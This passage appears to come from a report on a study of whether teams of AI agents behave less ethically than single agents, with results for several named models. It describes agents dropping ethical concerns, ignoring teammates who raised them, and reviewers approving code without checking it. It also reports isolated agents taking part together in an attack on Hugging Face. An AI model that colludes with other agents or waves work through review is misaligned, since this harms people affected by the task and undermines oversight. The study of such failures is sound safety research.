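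The gap seems to have two causes, based on the logs. A worker with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, often left ethics out of its reasoning because its subtask didn't mention it, while a single agent could see the whole problem. Agents that did raise concerns had little effect. Others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, and code reviewers tended to approve code without checking for conflicts with their own work. The gap changed little across 90 sampled teams of varying size and structure, and simply adding reviewers did not close it.

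Infobae reports that in July 2026, agents that should have been isolated from one another took part together in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that investigators found ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

The consulting and software results depend strongly on the model. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall in a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini did worse on business goals than a single agent, partly because the agents failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues chose tasks likely to bring out a conflict, so we can't assume that gaps of this size are typical of teams in ordinary use.

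Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in consulting and sepsis treatment, but not in news recommendations. There, it raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored better than a single agent running the older model, but a developer who tested only one copy of Opus 4.5 would still have overestimated how well a team behaves.
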